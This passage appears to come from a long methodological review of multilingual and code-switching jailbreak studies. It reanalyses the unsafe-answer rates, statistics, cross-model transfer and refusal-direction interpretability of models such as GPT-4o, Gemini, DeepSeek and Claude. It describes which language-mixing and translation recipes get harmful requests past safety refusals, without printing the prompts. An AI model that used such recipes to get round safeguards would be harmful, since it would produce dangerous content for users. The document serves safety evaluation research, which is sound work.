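Yoo and colleagues conclude that mixing within a sentence is the most effective method, followed by mixing between sentences and then plain translation. That order is right for GPT-4o, but plain Javanese alone accounts for 7.4 points of the 12.4-point rise, which leaves about 5 for the mixing. For Llama 3 (8B), Qwen 1.5 (7B) and Mistral (7B), plain Javanese accounts for 71% to 79% of the rise. GPT-3.5 is the main exception, at 25%, so mixing may have mattered much more there. Claude 3 Sonnet was less safe in plain Korean than with the mixed prompts.

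Even the remaining 5 points are uncertain, because the table has no row for Bengali or Swahili, which are also in the mix. In Deng and colleagues' 2023 experiment, ChatGPT was much less safe in Bengali than in Javanese. If GPT-4o was also less safe in Bengali, plain Bengali prompts might have drawn as many unsafe answers as the mixed ones. Yoo and colleagues already had all nine translations, and running each one separately would have settled this.

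The sentence-level result is hard to interpret because it is only one point above the Javanese result, and the sentence-level prompts add harmless questions as well as languages.

### More languages and rarer languages

Yoo and colleagues ran a side experiment with sets of two to ten languages and found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8B) gave more unsafe answers as the number of languages rose. They read this as evidence that mixing more languages makes models weaker.

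But a larger set of languages is also more likely to include one that the model handles badly. Of the 45 possible pairs, 24 (53%) include Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. The share rises to 83% for sets of four and 97% for sets of six, and every set of eight or ten includes at least one. If a few words of Bengali are enough to get past a safeguard, the unsafe rate would rise with the number of languages even if the number had no effect of its own. To separate the two effects, a builder could compare sets of different sizes that all contain the same low-resource language.

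The rate for ten languages is also less precise than the others. There is only one way to choose all ten, so it is based on 315 prompts, compared with 66,150 for sets of four.

To test the effect of resource level, Yoo and colleagues used sets of six languages and gave each language a weight: 0 for English, 1 for high-resource, 2 for medium-resource and 3 for low-resource. The total weight of a set ranged from 7 to 15, and sets with higher totals led to more unsafe answers. The number of languages can't explain this rise, because it was the same in every set. But a total of 7 is possible only with English in the set, and a total of 15 only without it, so the rise could come from adding languages with little training text, from removing English, or both. GPT-4o may also write worse Javanese than Italian, in which case prompt quality changes along with the total.

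### Moving the foreign words to another part of the request

The component-swap study asks a narrower question: does it matter which part of the request is in the foreign language? Zhou and colleagues compared each request with only its instruction translated ("Escribe una carta to my sister") and with only its content translated ("Write a letter to mi hermana"). The result is a difference in refusal rates:

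swap = refusal rate with the instruction translated − refusal rate with the content translated

A positive swap means that the model refuses less often when the harmful content is in the foreign language. The table gives the swaps in percentage points for the same 190 harmful requests, except two or three for which Gemini returned nothing. The brackets show 95% intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

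| Model | Refusals, all English | Spanish swap | Chinese swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 [1.6, 9.1] | +5.3 [1.1, 9.5] |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 [1.6, 8.9] | −0.5 [−2.6, 1.6] |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 [0.0, 1.6] | +1.6 [−0.5, 4.2] |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 [8.4, 18.9] | +2.6 [−3.2, 8.4] |

These averages depend on a small number of requests. Gemini treated the two Spanish versions of most requests alike. Out of 188 requests, it refused only the version with the translated instruction in 12 cases and only the version with the translated content in 2. The difference of 10 requests is the 5.3 points.

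Among 20 tests of effects that don't exist, on average one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Zhou and colleagues ran many tests, so they used the Holm correction. It adjusts each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

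Six tests were fixed in advance for Gemini and DeepSeek. The smallest p-value came from the test of whether DeepSeek's Spanish and Chinese swaps differ. The two Spanish swaps had the next smallest, 0.013 each, which the correction multiplies by 5 to give 0.065, just above the 0.05 limit. Gemini's Chinese swap also has a corrected p-value of 0.065. So none of the three positive swaps is significant after correction, though all three intervals exclude zero. With the second judge's labels, the two Spanish swaps are significant after correction, at 0.017 and 0.025. Because their significance depends on which judge labels the answers, the Spanish results are suggestive at best.

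The Spanish swap has a much stronger effect on Mistral. Mistral refused only the version with the translated instruction for 28 requests, and only the other version for 2. The effect remains significant after correcting for all 12 swap and language-difference tests across the four models, and it is 12.1 points when scored by the second judge. Zhou and colleagues call the result exploratory because they added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini after seeing the first results. They also reused the same 190 requests, so the result still needs a test on new ones.

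A small swap doesn't mean that translation had no effect, as the unsafe answers show:

| Unsafe answers | All English | Instruction in Spanish | Content in Spanish | Instruction in Chinese | Content in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 11.6% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

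Switching which piece was in Chinese made little difference for DeepSeek or Mistral. Chinese barely affected DeepSeek wherever it appeared, while Mistral gave far more unsafe answers when either piece was in Chinese.

The study also gives some evidence on whether mixing more languages leads to more unsafe answers. Some versions of the prompts have both pieces in the same foreign language, and others have one in Spanish and the other in Chinese, which makes three languages with the English frame. The published rates of unsafe answers for two and three languages average 10.6% and 10.6% for Gemini, 7.4% and 7.6% for DeepSeek, and 22.7% and 21.9% for Mistral. Adding a third language therefore did not visibly raise the rate. But three languages is far fewer than CSRT's ten, and Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource.

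### Why translated length is still a problem

Translating the content puts more than twice as much of the prompt into Chinese as translating the instruction, so a positive swap could mean only that models are less safe when more of the prompt is foreign, wherever the foreign text is. All four models got the same Chinese prompts, but their swaps ranged from −0.5 to 5.3, so the extra text can't have the same effect on every model. It could still fully explain Gemini's swap. A builder could test this with requests that have long instructions and short content, which would reverse the difference in length.

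Translation quality differed too. After translation into Chinese and back, the instructions matched their originals more closely than the content did (0.81 against 0.76 on a scale up to 1). Zhou and colleagues split the requests by which piece matched its original more closely, and all three positive swaps stayed positive in both groups. This suggests that poor translation isn't the full explanation, but the smaller groups had only 43 to 49 requests and none was significant alone.

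The study also can't show whether a mixed sentence is more dangerous than one entirely in Spanish. Zhou and colleagues collected answers to whole-sentence translations but left them out of the reported comparisons, so every translated piece in those comparisons has an English frame around it.

### Mixing against other ways of rewording

The surface-form study does have that comparison for Chinese, and it is the only one of the five main studies with an English rewording as a control. Zhou and colleagues made the English paraphrases by translating each request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. They sent all five forms of 370 requests to five models:

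| Unsafe answers | English original | English paraphrase | Fully Chinese | Chinese–English mix | Indirect question | Unsafe in any form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% |
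| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% |

Mixing didn't noticeably raise the unsafe rate for any of the models. The largest increase from mixing, compared with the English original, was 0.3 points, for DeepSeek-V3. No form of the prompts had the highest unsafe rate for every model. Of the 20 comparisons with the original, six were significant after correction, and five of those were decreases. The only significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini, when the prompts were fully translated into Chinese.

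The last column counts a request as unsafe if at least one of its five forms got an unsafe answer. For every model, this rate is 3.3 to 12.9 points higher than the rate for its worst single form. Different requests fail in different forms, so testing only one form misses some failures. On average, testing one form found 53% of the requests that failed in any form, and testing three found 85%. These figures are for the five forms in the study, and another set with more languages could give quite different results.

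I would be careful with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap. It refused 63.2% of the mixed prompts and 71.4% of the originals, but it also gave fewer unsafe answers to the mixed prompts. Many of its answers must have been neither refusals nor unsafe. The study's 256-token limit may have cut some of them off before anything harmful appeared.

The component-swap results seem to conflict with these. In the earlier study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same 15.1% unsafe rate on the English and mixed prompts, but in the component-swap study, a Chinese content piece nearly tripled its unsafe rate. The earlier study chose which noun phrases to translate by an alternating pattern, so the most harmful words could stay in English. It also included copyright requests, which the later study ended up without, and its shorter answer limit may have hidden some unsafe answers. Any of these could explain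 the difference. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of Chinese–English mixing depends heavily on what the builder translates.

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that unusual structure can affect safety without language mixing. The researchers compared harmful requests with versions that had the same meaning but were translated, spread over several turns of conversation or divided among several images, and found that the safety of the answers changed with the structure. They also proposed a defence that rewrites an input into a simpler structure before checking it, and they report that it increased refusals of harmful inputs but not of harmless ones. CSRT has no English control for unusual structure. To add one, testers could shuffle the words of the English prompts, or replace some with rare synonyms, until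 models understand them about as poorly as the ten-language sentences.

A model's poor understanding of mixed-language prompts can also hide an effect of mixing. Winata and colleagues report that question-answering performance falls by about 11% on average when questions mix languages. If mixing weakens a safeguard but also confuses the model, the two effects could offset each other and leave the rate of unsafe answers unchanged.

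### How much of a gap can be chance

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To measure this variation, Zhou and colleagues sent the original English prompts from the surface-form study five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. DeepSeek-V3 changed its wording in 98% of the repeats, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe with either model. Rewording the prompts exposed new failures in 9.2% and 6.2% of the requests, so random variation doesn't explain those two models' results. Zhou and colleagues didn't run this check on the other three models, which include Gemini 2.5 Pro.

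Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 risky prompts on four models at temperature 0, first three times each and then 100 times each. For every model, the share of prompts that never failed was lower with 100 runs, so some prompts that look safe in three runs fail eventually. He counts gibberish and any non-refusal as failures, not only harmful answers. He also warns that repeated answers may not be independent, in which case the true uncertainty is larger than the usual formulas give.

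The pilot for the component-swap study shows how much results from a small sample can change when a model answers the same prompts again. For 38 requests with equal numbers of translated pieces, Gemini's first answers gave a 7.9-point gap in the rate of unsafe answers between translating the content and translating the instruction, a difference of only three requests. Its second answers gave no gap.

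### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even if each model always gave the same answer, a different sample of requests would give a different rate. Take the comparison at the centre of the English-only claim. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 23.46% on the mixed prompts made from model translations and 26.03% on those made from human translations. To tell two such rates apart with independent sets of prompts, the usual formula is:

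prompts per set = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 comes from two conventions: a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With the CSRT figures:

7.85 × (0.1796 + 0.1925) ÷ 0.0257² ≈ 4,400 prompts per set

Yoo and colleagues had 315 prompts per set. With independent sets of that size, they could reliably detect only differences of nearly 10 points or more at these rates. The 12.4-point rise from English to word-level mixing is large enough, but detecting the 5-point gap between Javanese and word-level mixing would take about 1,100 prompts per set.

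The CSRT sets aren't independent, however, because both start from the same 315 requests. A paired analysis uses this by comparing the two versions of each request. Some requests are so blatant that a model refuses every version, and others are so mild that it answers them all. In independent sets, one set may happen to contain more of the mild requests, and this adds noise. In a paired comparison the mild requests are the same on both sides, and only the requests whose outcome changes provide evidence. The approximate number needed is:

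requests = 7.85 × share of requests whose outcome changes ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of requests whose outcome changes | Requests needed to detect 2.57 points |
|---|---|
| 37% (no link between the two outcomes) | 4,400 |
| 16% | 1,900 |
| 7% | 830 |

When Zhou and colleagues moved the Spanish from one piece to the other in the component-swap study, the outcome changed for 7% of requests with Gemini and 16% with Mistral. If the same shares changed in CSRT, a test would still need 830 to 1,900 requests, several times the number available. The published CSRT table gives only the total rate for each set, so readers can't count the requests whose outcome changed. Publishing the label for every prompt would let them do so without new tests.

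Pairing doesn't guarantee enough statistical power. In the surface-form study, the typical comparison had only 26 requests whose outcome changed. Zhou and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect an effect only if about 78% of those changes (roughly 20 of 26) went in the same direction. Several of their "no difference" results may therefore be real differences of a few points that the study was too small to detect.

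### Uneven safety training as the cause

Researchers usually attribute the unsafe answers to the mismatch that Deng and colleagues described, in which models learn many languages but get their safety training mostly in English. Yoo and colleagues propose a version of this explanation because they found that unsafe answers increase as languages become rarer. But models also understand rarer languages less well, and the translations are worse. Yoo and colleagues didn't vary the training, so their finding can't separate its effect from these other two.

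DeepSeek's results in the component-swap study fit the explanation better. The model's swap was 5.8 points larger in Spanish than in Chinese (interval 2.1 to 9.5), and the difference holds after correction for all 46 tests in the main analysis. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so its safety training plausibly included a lot of Chinese. Zhou and colleagues don't make that argument. They had no information about the training data, so they list uneven exposure to languages as an untested hypothesis.

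Another way to test the explanation is to look inside the models. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. Researchers can average the activations for harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract. The result is a direction in the space of activations. Calling the direction v and a prompt's activations h, they get a harmfulness score:

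score = h · v

The score is higher when the activations look more like those of harmful prompts. Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse seem to be partly separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the prompt is harmful, while activations at the formatting markers after it cluster by whether the model refuses. Llama 3 (8B) refused 96.0% of harmful instructions with those markers and 58.9% without them.

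A model could therefore fail in another language either because it doesn't detect the harm at all or because it detects the harm too weakly to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, a model refuses when its harm score is above 5. Harmful prompts average 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, while harmless prompts average 1 and −1. The score separates harmful from harmless prompts in both languages, but the model would answer most of the harmful Swahili prompts.

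Ifebi and colleagues found this second pattern in the three models tested in Minionese, Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Aya Expanse (8B). For languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the models' activations, even though the models often complied. For Yorùbá and Zulu, the classifier's accuracy fell close to chance in the later layers, which suggests that the harm signal had broken down in those languages.

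Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations between internal signals and answers. Some also differ between models. Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in Aya (a correlation of −0.79) and Llama (−0.68), but with a stronger refusal signal in Qwen (+0.53).

More importantly for mixed-language tests, Ifebi and colleagues made these measurements on fully translated prompts. They explain the effect of code-switching differently, saying that it disrupts the process by which a model identifies the language. Their evidence is that unsafe rates vary less between common and rare languages for mixed prompts than for translated ones. But a mixed Minionese prompt is mostly English whatever the other language is, so one would expect less variation anyway. They leave for future work the direct test, which is to change the activations and see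 how the answers change.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that kind of test on translated prompts, using three open models and 23 languages. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Harmfulness scores were also lower in the low-resource languages, but in most of them the scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts well. Removing the direction from the activations cut refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding it raised refusals in low-resource languages, although some prompts still got through and rarer languages needed a larger addition. This is causal evidence that the strength of the signal affects refusal.

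The study's results for the rarest languages also differ from Minionese's. Aziz and colleagues' scores stayed far above guessing in every language, including Yorùbá. Both studies tested Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Llama 3.1 (8B). The results may be compatible, because Aziz and colleagues measured the signal in middle layers, while Minionese's classifier did worst in late ones.

Adding the English signal works better in some languages than in others. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), adding it cut a model's compliance with harmful prompts from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. Compliance also fell in Bashkir and Tajik, from 88% and 92%, but was still 41% and 43%.

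Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced the failure further in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Its harm directions were nearly the same in English and five Indian languages. Strengthening this harm signal at every step of the answer turned 65% of the harmful requests the model had complied with into refusals, while it refused only 4% of the harmless ones. In the middle layers, the parts of the model most linked to harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages, but in the last layer they hardly overlapped at all. They suggest that recognition of harm is shared across languages but has to pass through language-specific parts to become a refusal, and that these parts can fail in one language alone. They studied only this model in depth, though part of the pattern also appeared in a second model.

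If the same mechanism applies to mixed prompts, a half-English sentence should have a harm signal between those of the English and fully translated versions. Mixing would then be less dangerous than translating the whole request into the weaker language. TukaBench's averages and Minionese's Yorùbá results fit that prediction, but CSRT's results don't, because five of its six models were less safe with mixed prompts than with plain Javanese ones. Researchers could test whether the mechanism applies by measuring the harm signal in the English, mixed and translated versions of each request, then strengthening it in the mixed version to see whether refusals return.

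## Whether the prompts work on other models and in other languages

Evaluators build a test set to use it more than once, on models that don't exist yet and for people who speak other languages. In jailbreak research, an attack "transfers" if it also works somewhere other than where its makers developed it. For mixed-language tests, that can mean any of these:

- Prompt transfer: a prompt that draws an unsafe answer from one model also draws one from another.
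- Recipe transfer: the same way of making prompts raises the unsafe rate on another model, even if different prompts succeed there.
- Language transfer: a result for one mix, such as Swahili–English, also holds for another, such as Korean–English.

Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others.

CSRT is a fair test of prompts and recipes in one respect, because its prompts weren't fitted to any of the ten models. GPT-4o wrote them from translations, and Yoo and colleagues didn't adjust them in response to any model's answers. Attackers often do refine a prompt against one model, and it may then do worse on others because they fitted it to the first.

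### The same prompts on ten models in 2024

All six models in the main comparison gave more unsafe answers to the mixed prompts than to the English ones, so the method transferred well among mid-2024 models. Unsafe rates on the mixed prompts ranged from 3.18% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 46.74% for Qwen 1.5 (7B). Claude's low rate may partly reflect training on the seed prompts.

The six models also rank in the same order in English and in the mix. From safest to least safe, they are Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 (8B), Mistral (7B) and Qwen 1.5 (7B). Two unrelated orders would match by chance once in 720 tries. Mixing multiplied each model's unsafe rate by between 1.9 and 2.5, so it changed the estimate of how unsafe each model was but not the ranking. Part of the match may come from the judge, GPT-4o, which labelled every answer and could have tended to mark one model's style as unsafe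 in both English and the mix.

GPT-4o's own rate, 26.03%, was the second lowest of the six, so there is no sign that a model is especially weak against mixtures it wrote itself.

Larger models also gave fewer unsafe answers, refused more often and understood the prompts better in all three families that Yoo and colleagues compared: Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, and three sizes of Qwen 1.5. They relate this to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as they grow. Three families are too few to support a law well, and Mixtral differs from Mistral 7B in design as well as size. Still, small open models are cheap to run, and a prompt set tested only on them will probably look more effective than it is on larger ones. Minionese has this limitation, since its three models have 7 or 8 billion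 parameters.

### Why average rates don't show prompt transfer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder sends 1,000 mixed prompts to two models. Model A gives unsafe answers to 300 of them (30%) and model B to 260 (26%). It is tempting to conclude that the prompts transfer, because they work about equally well on both. If the two models' failures were unrelated, they would still share some:

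0.30 × 0.26 = 0.078, or 78 prompts

The same two averages are compatible with very different overlaps.

| Prompts that work on both models | Chance that a prompt that worked on A also works on B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 78 | 26% (the same as for any prompt) |
| 180 | 60% |
| 260 | 87% |

Success on A helps predict success on B only in the last two rows. In the second row, the 300 prompts that worked on A would test B no better than 300 prompts picked at random. Dividing the observed overlap by the overlap expected from chance measures the transfer. A value of 1 means no transfer beyond chance, and 180 shared prompts give 180 ÷ 78 = 2.3.

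Even a high overlap between the failures of models A and B doesn't prove that the mixing transfers, because some seed requests are so mild that nearly every model answers them in any language. To exclude these, the builder needs four labels for each request, covering both models in English and both in the mix. The builder can then keep only the requests that both models handled safely in English and measure how often B fails on the mixed versions that A fails on.

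Totals alone can occasionally show that most prompts don't transfer between two models. Of the 315 CSRT prompts, 10 (3.18%) worked on Claude 3 Sonnet and about 147 (46.74%) worked on Qwen. Even if all 10 also worked on Qwen, about 137 worked on Qwen but not on Claude, so a prompt that worked on Qwen had at most a 7% chance of working on Claude. About 136 prompts worked on Mistral, but the totals don't show how many of those also worked on Qwen. It could be all 136 or, since 147 + 136 is less than 315, none.

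Yoo and colleagues report rates for each model, as do Akinode and colleagues for TukaBench. Zhou and colleagues count individual requests in the component-swap study, but only to compare two versions of a request on the same model. However, all four of their models answered the same prompts, and they released their labels with the paper, so anyone should be able to compute the overlap between models.

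TukaBench could also help test whether prompts work across models, because Akinode and colleagues released their human labels for five models' answers to the same 300 prompts. By these labels, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 47.0% of the prompts and GPT-5.2 to 25.7%. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 36 prompts would be expected to get unsafe answers from both, and the largest possible number is 77. The actual number would indicate how well a prompt's success on one OpenAI model predicts its success on a later one. However, these prompts are entirely in African languages, so the result would apply to translated prompts and not to mixed-language ones.

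### Newer models and fully translated prompts

TukaBench tests the widest range of newer models. It reports results for prompts written entirely in an African language separately from results for mixed prompts, and the two differ. The table below shows results for the first group, with each figure averaged over three sets of harmful prompts: the JailbreakBench translations, the versions adapted to African settings and the locally written requests.

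| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in six African languages | Deflected in six African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Grok 3 | 32.8% | 31.5% | 22.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 12.6% |

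Translation no longer makes every model less safe. Of the 16 models in the full comparison, ten gave more unsafe answers in African languages than in English and six gave fewer. The average rate of unsafe answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. The clearest exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate more than doubled. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model from the same company, was slightly safer in African languages, so a result for one of a company's models can be badly wrong for another.

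Newer versions generally did better than older ones. GPT-5.2's rate in African languages is well under half of GPT-4o's, and Grok 4.3's is about a third of Grok 3's. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks safest at 2.4%, but that is a share of all prompts, including the 44.0% it deflected without giving a usable answer.

All of these rates come from GPT-4.1 as judge, which seems to miss unsafe answers in African languages, so the right-hand columns may make the models look safer than they are. This would distort the comparison with English most, because the judge probably misses fewer unsafe answers in English.

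### Newer models and mixed prompts

TukaBench includes each of the 343 locally written requests in English, in full translation and in a version mixed with English. The next table compares unsafe answers to the three versions. The last two columns are averages over Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yorùbá.

| Model | English | African language | Mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
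| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 23.6% | 17.2% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7% | 28.9% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.8% | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 22.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.3% | 22.2% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 2.7% | 26.8% |

In CSRT, mixing languages doubled the rate of unsafe answers. In this test, mixing raised the rate above English by about one percentage point for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which is within chance for 343 requests, and lowered it for the other five models with English results. Across these seven models, the average rate was 20.6% for English prompts and 17.4% for mixed prompts.

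Mixing didn't raise the unsafe rate much compared with full translation either. Of the 12 models with complete results, eight had a lower unsafe rate on the mixed prompts and four had a higher one. Three of the four increases were under one point.

The fourth is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate went from 2.7% to 26.8%. It increased in all six languages, by between 18.4 points in Yorùbá and 27.7 in Swahili, so one bad batch of prompts doesn't explain the change. Meanwhile, Gemini's deflections fell from about 60% to 9% and its refusals rose from about 37% to 64%. Gemini seems to have engaged with requests it had been missing once they included English words, refusing about half of them and complying with the rest. If so, it was less safe in African languages than its 2.7% rate suggested.

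The jump in Gemini 3.1 Pro's deflections may be partly technical. The model also deflected 21.9% of the prompts in plain English, while no other model deflected more than 9.1%, and a model of its generation is unlikely to misunderstand a fifth of English requests. The judge's instructions define a deflection as an "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive" answer, so answers that stopped too soon would count. If Gemini used up its length limit on reasoning more often with some versions of the prompts than others, that would account for part of the jump. Reading a sample of the deflected answers would show whether this happened.

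Mixing in English reduced deflections for ten of the 12 models, but the share of deflections rose from 12.6% to 36.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 20.0% to 40.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (27B). Akinode and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mixing in English reliably reduces deflections. Qwen 3.5 gave unsafe answers to only 4.8% of the mixed prompts, one of the lowest rates in TukaBench, whereas its 2024 predecessor had the highest rate in CSRT. Because Qwen 3.5 deflected so many prompts, its low rate is weak evidence of safety.

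### Does the 2024 advantage of mixing still hold?

The later studies don't generally find the doubling seen in CSRT, but newer models aren't necessarily the reason, because results vary even for GPT-4o. Mixing languages raised its unsafe rate by 12.4 points in CSRT and 0.6 points in TukaBench. In the surface-form study of August 2026, its rate fell by about a point when Zhou and colleagues mixed Chinese into English. The three teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but much of the difference probably comes from the tests.

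The most obvious difference is how the prompts mix languages. CSRT prompts contain almost eight languages on average and switch at nearly every word, while TukaBench prompts contain two, in a mixture that native speakers accepted as natural. A model could have become robust to TukaBench's prompts without being robust to CSRT's, and none of the four later studies ran CSRT's prompts on newer models. CSRT's 315 prompts are public, so anyone could do this, and it would be the most direct check on whether the 2024 result still holds.

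The English baselines also differ. Akinode and colleagues filtered out the English requests that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, which leaves less room for mixing to raise the rate. This effect should be largest for GPT-5.2 and smaller for models that fail on different requests. The filter wasn't severe, since GPT-5.2 still refused 83.1% of the remaining English requests.

The component-swap study of October 2026 started from requests that models almost always refused in English, which left more room for the unsafe rate to rise. Translating the harmful content clearly raised that rate for three of the four models, though for DeepSeek only in Spanish.

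The nine arrangements of English, Spanish and Chinese had little effect on GPT-5.4-mini, the small version of an OpenAI model from 2026. It refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the harmful requests in each arrangement. The main judge labelled five of its 2,691 answers unsafe. That total includes answers to harmless requests, which lower the rate, but even if all five unsafe answers were to the 1,710 harmful prompts in the main design, the rate would be 0.3%.

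The first judge labelled five answers unsafe and the second labelled 19, with only one answer in common. When unsafe answers are this rare, a test mostly measures the judges' errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise against ranking GPT-5.4-mini against the other models by unsafe rate. A builder whose prompts draw almost no unsafe answers can't tell from the rate alone whether the model is safe or the prompts are too easy.

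Mixing languages still exposes failures in some models with some recipes, but adds little or nothing in others. The models tested in TukaBench are no longer the newest. For example, Akinode and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as a judge but didn't test it. They also found that an automated attack optimised against each model generally raised unsafe rates further, so the results for fixed prompts are closer to a minimum than to the worst case.

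### From one language to another

Researchers usually use a language's resource level to predict whether it will be dangerous, but studies classify the same language differently. MultiJail classifies Swahili as low-resource, Minionese puts it in the third of four tiers, and in TukaBench it is the highest-resource African language.

Minionese gives the most systematic results by tier. Ifebi and colleagues grouped their 18 languages as follows:

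| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1, high | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2, mid-high | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3, mid-low | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4, low | Yorùbá, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

With fully translated prompts, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 (8B) averaged about 8% in Tier 1 and over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. In Tier 4 alone, the average was close to 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen 2.5 (7B) and 35% for Aya Expanse (8B). These rates aren't comparable with those in CSRT or TukaBench because Minionese counts every non-refusal as a success.

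Ifebi and colleagues describe a sharp boundary between Tiers 2 and 3. Llama is in a "refuse" regime in 75% of Tier 2 and 31% of Tier 3, Qwen in 88% and 50%, and Aya in 75% and 31%. These look like shares of combinations, not of prompts. Each tier has 16 combinations of four languages and four kinds of rewording, and 12, 14, 5 and 8 out of 16 round to those percentages. If so, the boundary for Llama is a drop of seven combinations, from 12 to 5, and one unusual language could account for up to four of them. Swahili is unusual. Its attack success rate with plain translation was 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya, although Aya otherwise got worse only gradually from tier to tier.

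Code-switched prompts depended less on the tier than fully translated ones. The comparison between the two kinds varied by model:

- On Llama, plain translation had the higher rate in Yorùbá (100%, against 82% for mixing) and Zulu (97%, against 85%).
- On Aya, mixing had a rate of 62% in both languages, well above the model's Tier 4 average of about 35% for plain translation.

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that code-switching dominates in Tier 4 and that this ordering is stable across models, but the Llama figures don't fit that conclusion. The scoring may also make plain translation look more dangerous relative to mixing than it is, because each misunderstanding adds to the success rate, and a fully Yorùbá prompt is harder for a small model to understand than an English sentence with a Yorùbá phrase in it.

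TukaBench provides better evidence on language transfer because it counts deflections separately. The table shows the percentage-point change in the unsafe rate from the full translation to the mixed version.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo | Chichewa | Swahili | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −3.5 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.3 | −7.3 | −6.7 | −8.8 | −6.1 | −12.8 |
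| Claude Opus 4.8 | −5.2 | 0.0 | +3.5 | −3.8 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | −6.1 | +4.7 | −1.2 | −2.6 | +4.4 | +5.0 |

In Yorùbá, mixing in English made GPT-5.2 and Haiku safer and DeepSeek less safe. The effect on DeepSeek also differed in direction between Amharic and Hausa. Each cell compares two sets of 343 answers, and a single rate near 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so many of the smaller changes are probably noise. There is no consistent order of languages, by resource level or otherwise, that would predict the effect of mixing English into a seventh language.

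Even without mixing, the language with the highest unsafe rate differs between models. On direct translations of JailbreakBench, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was highest in Amharic (22%), while Claude Haiku 4.5's was lowest in Amharic (8%) and highest in Yorùbá (58%).

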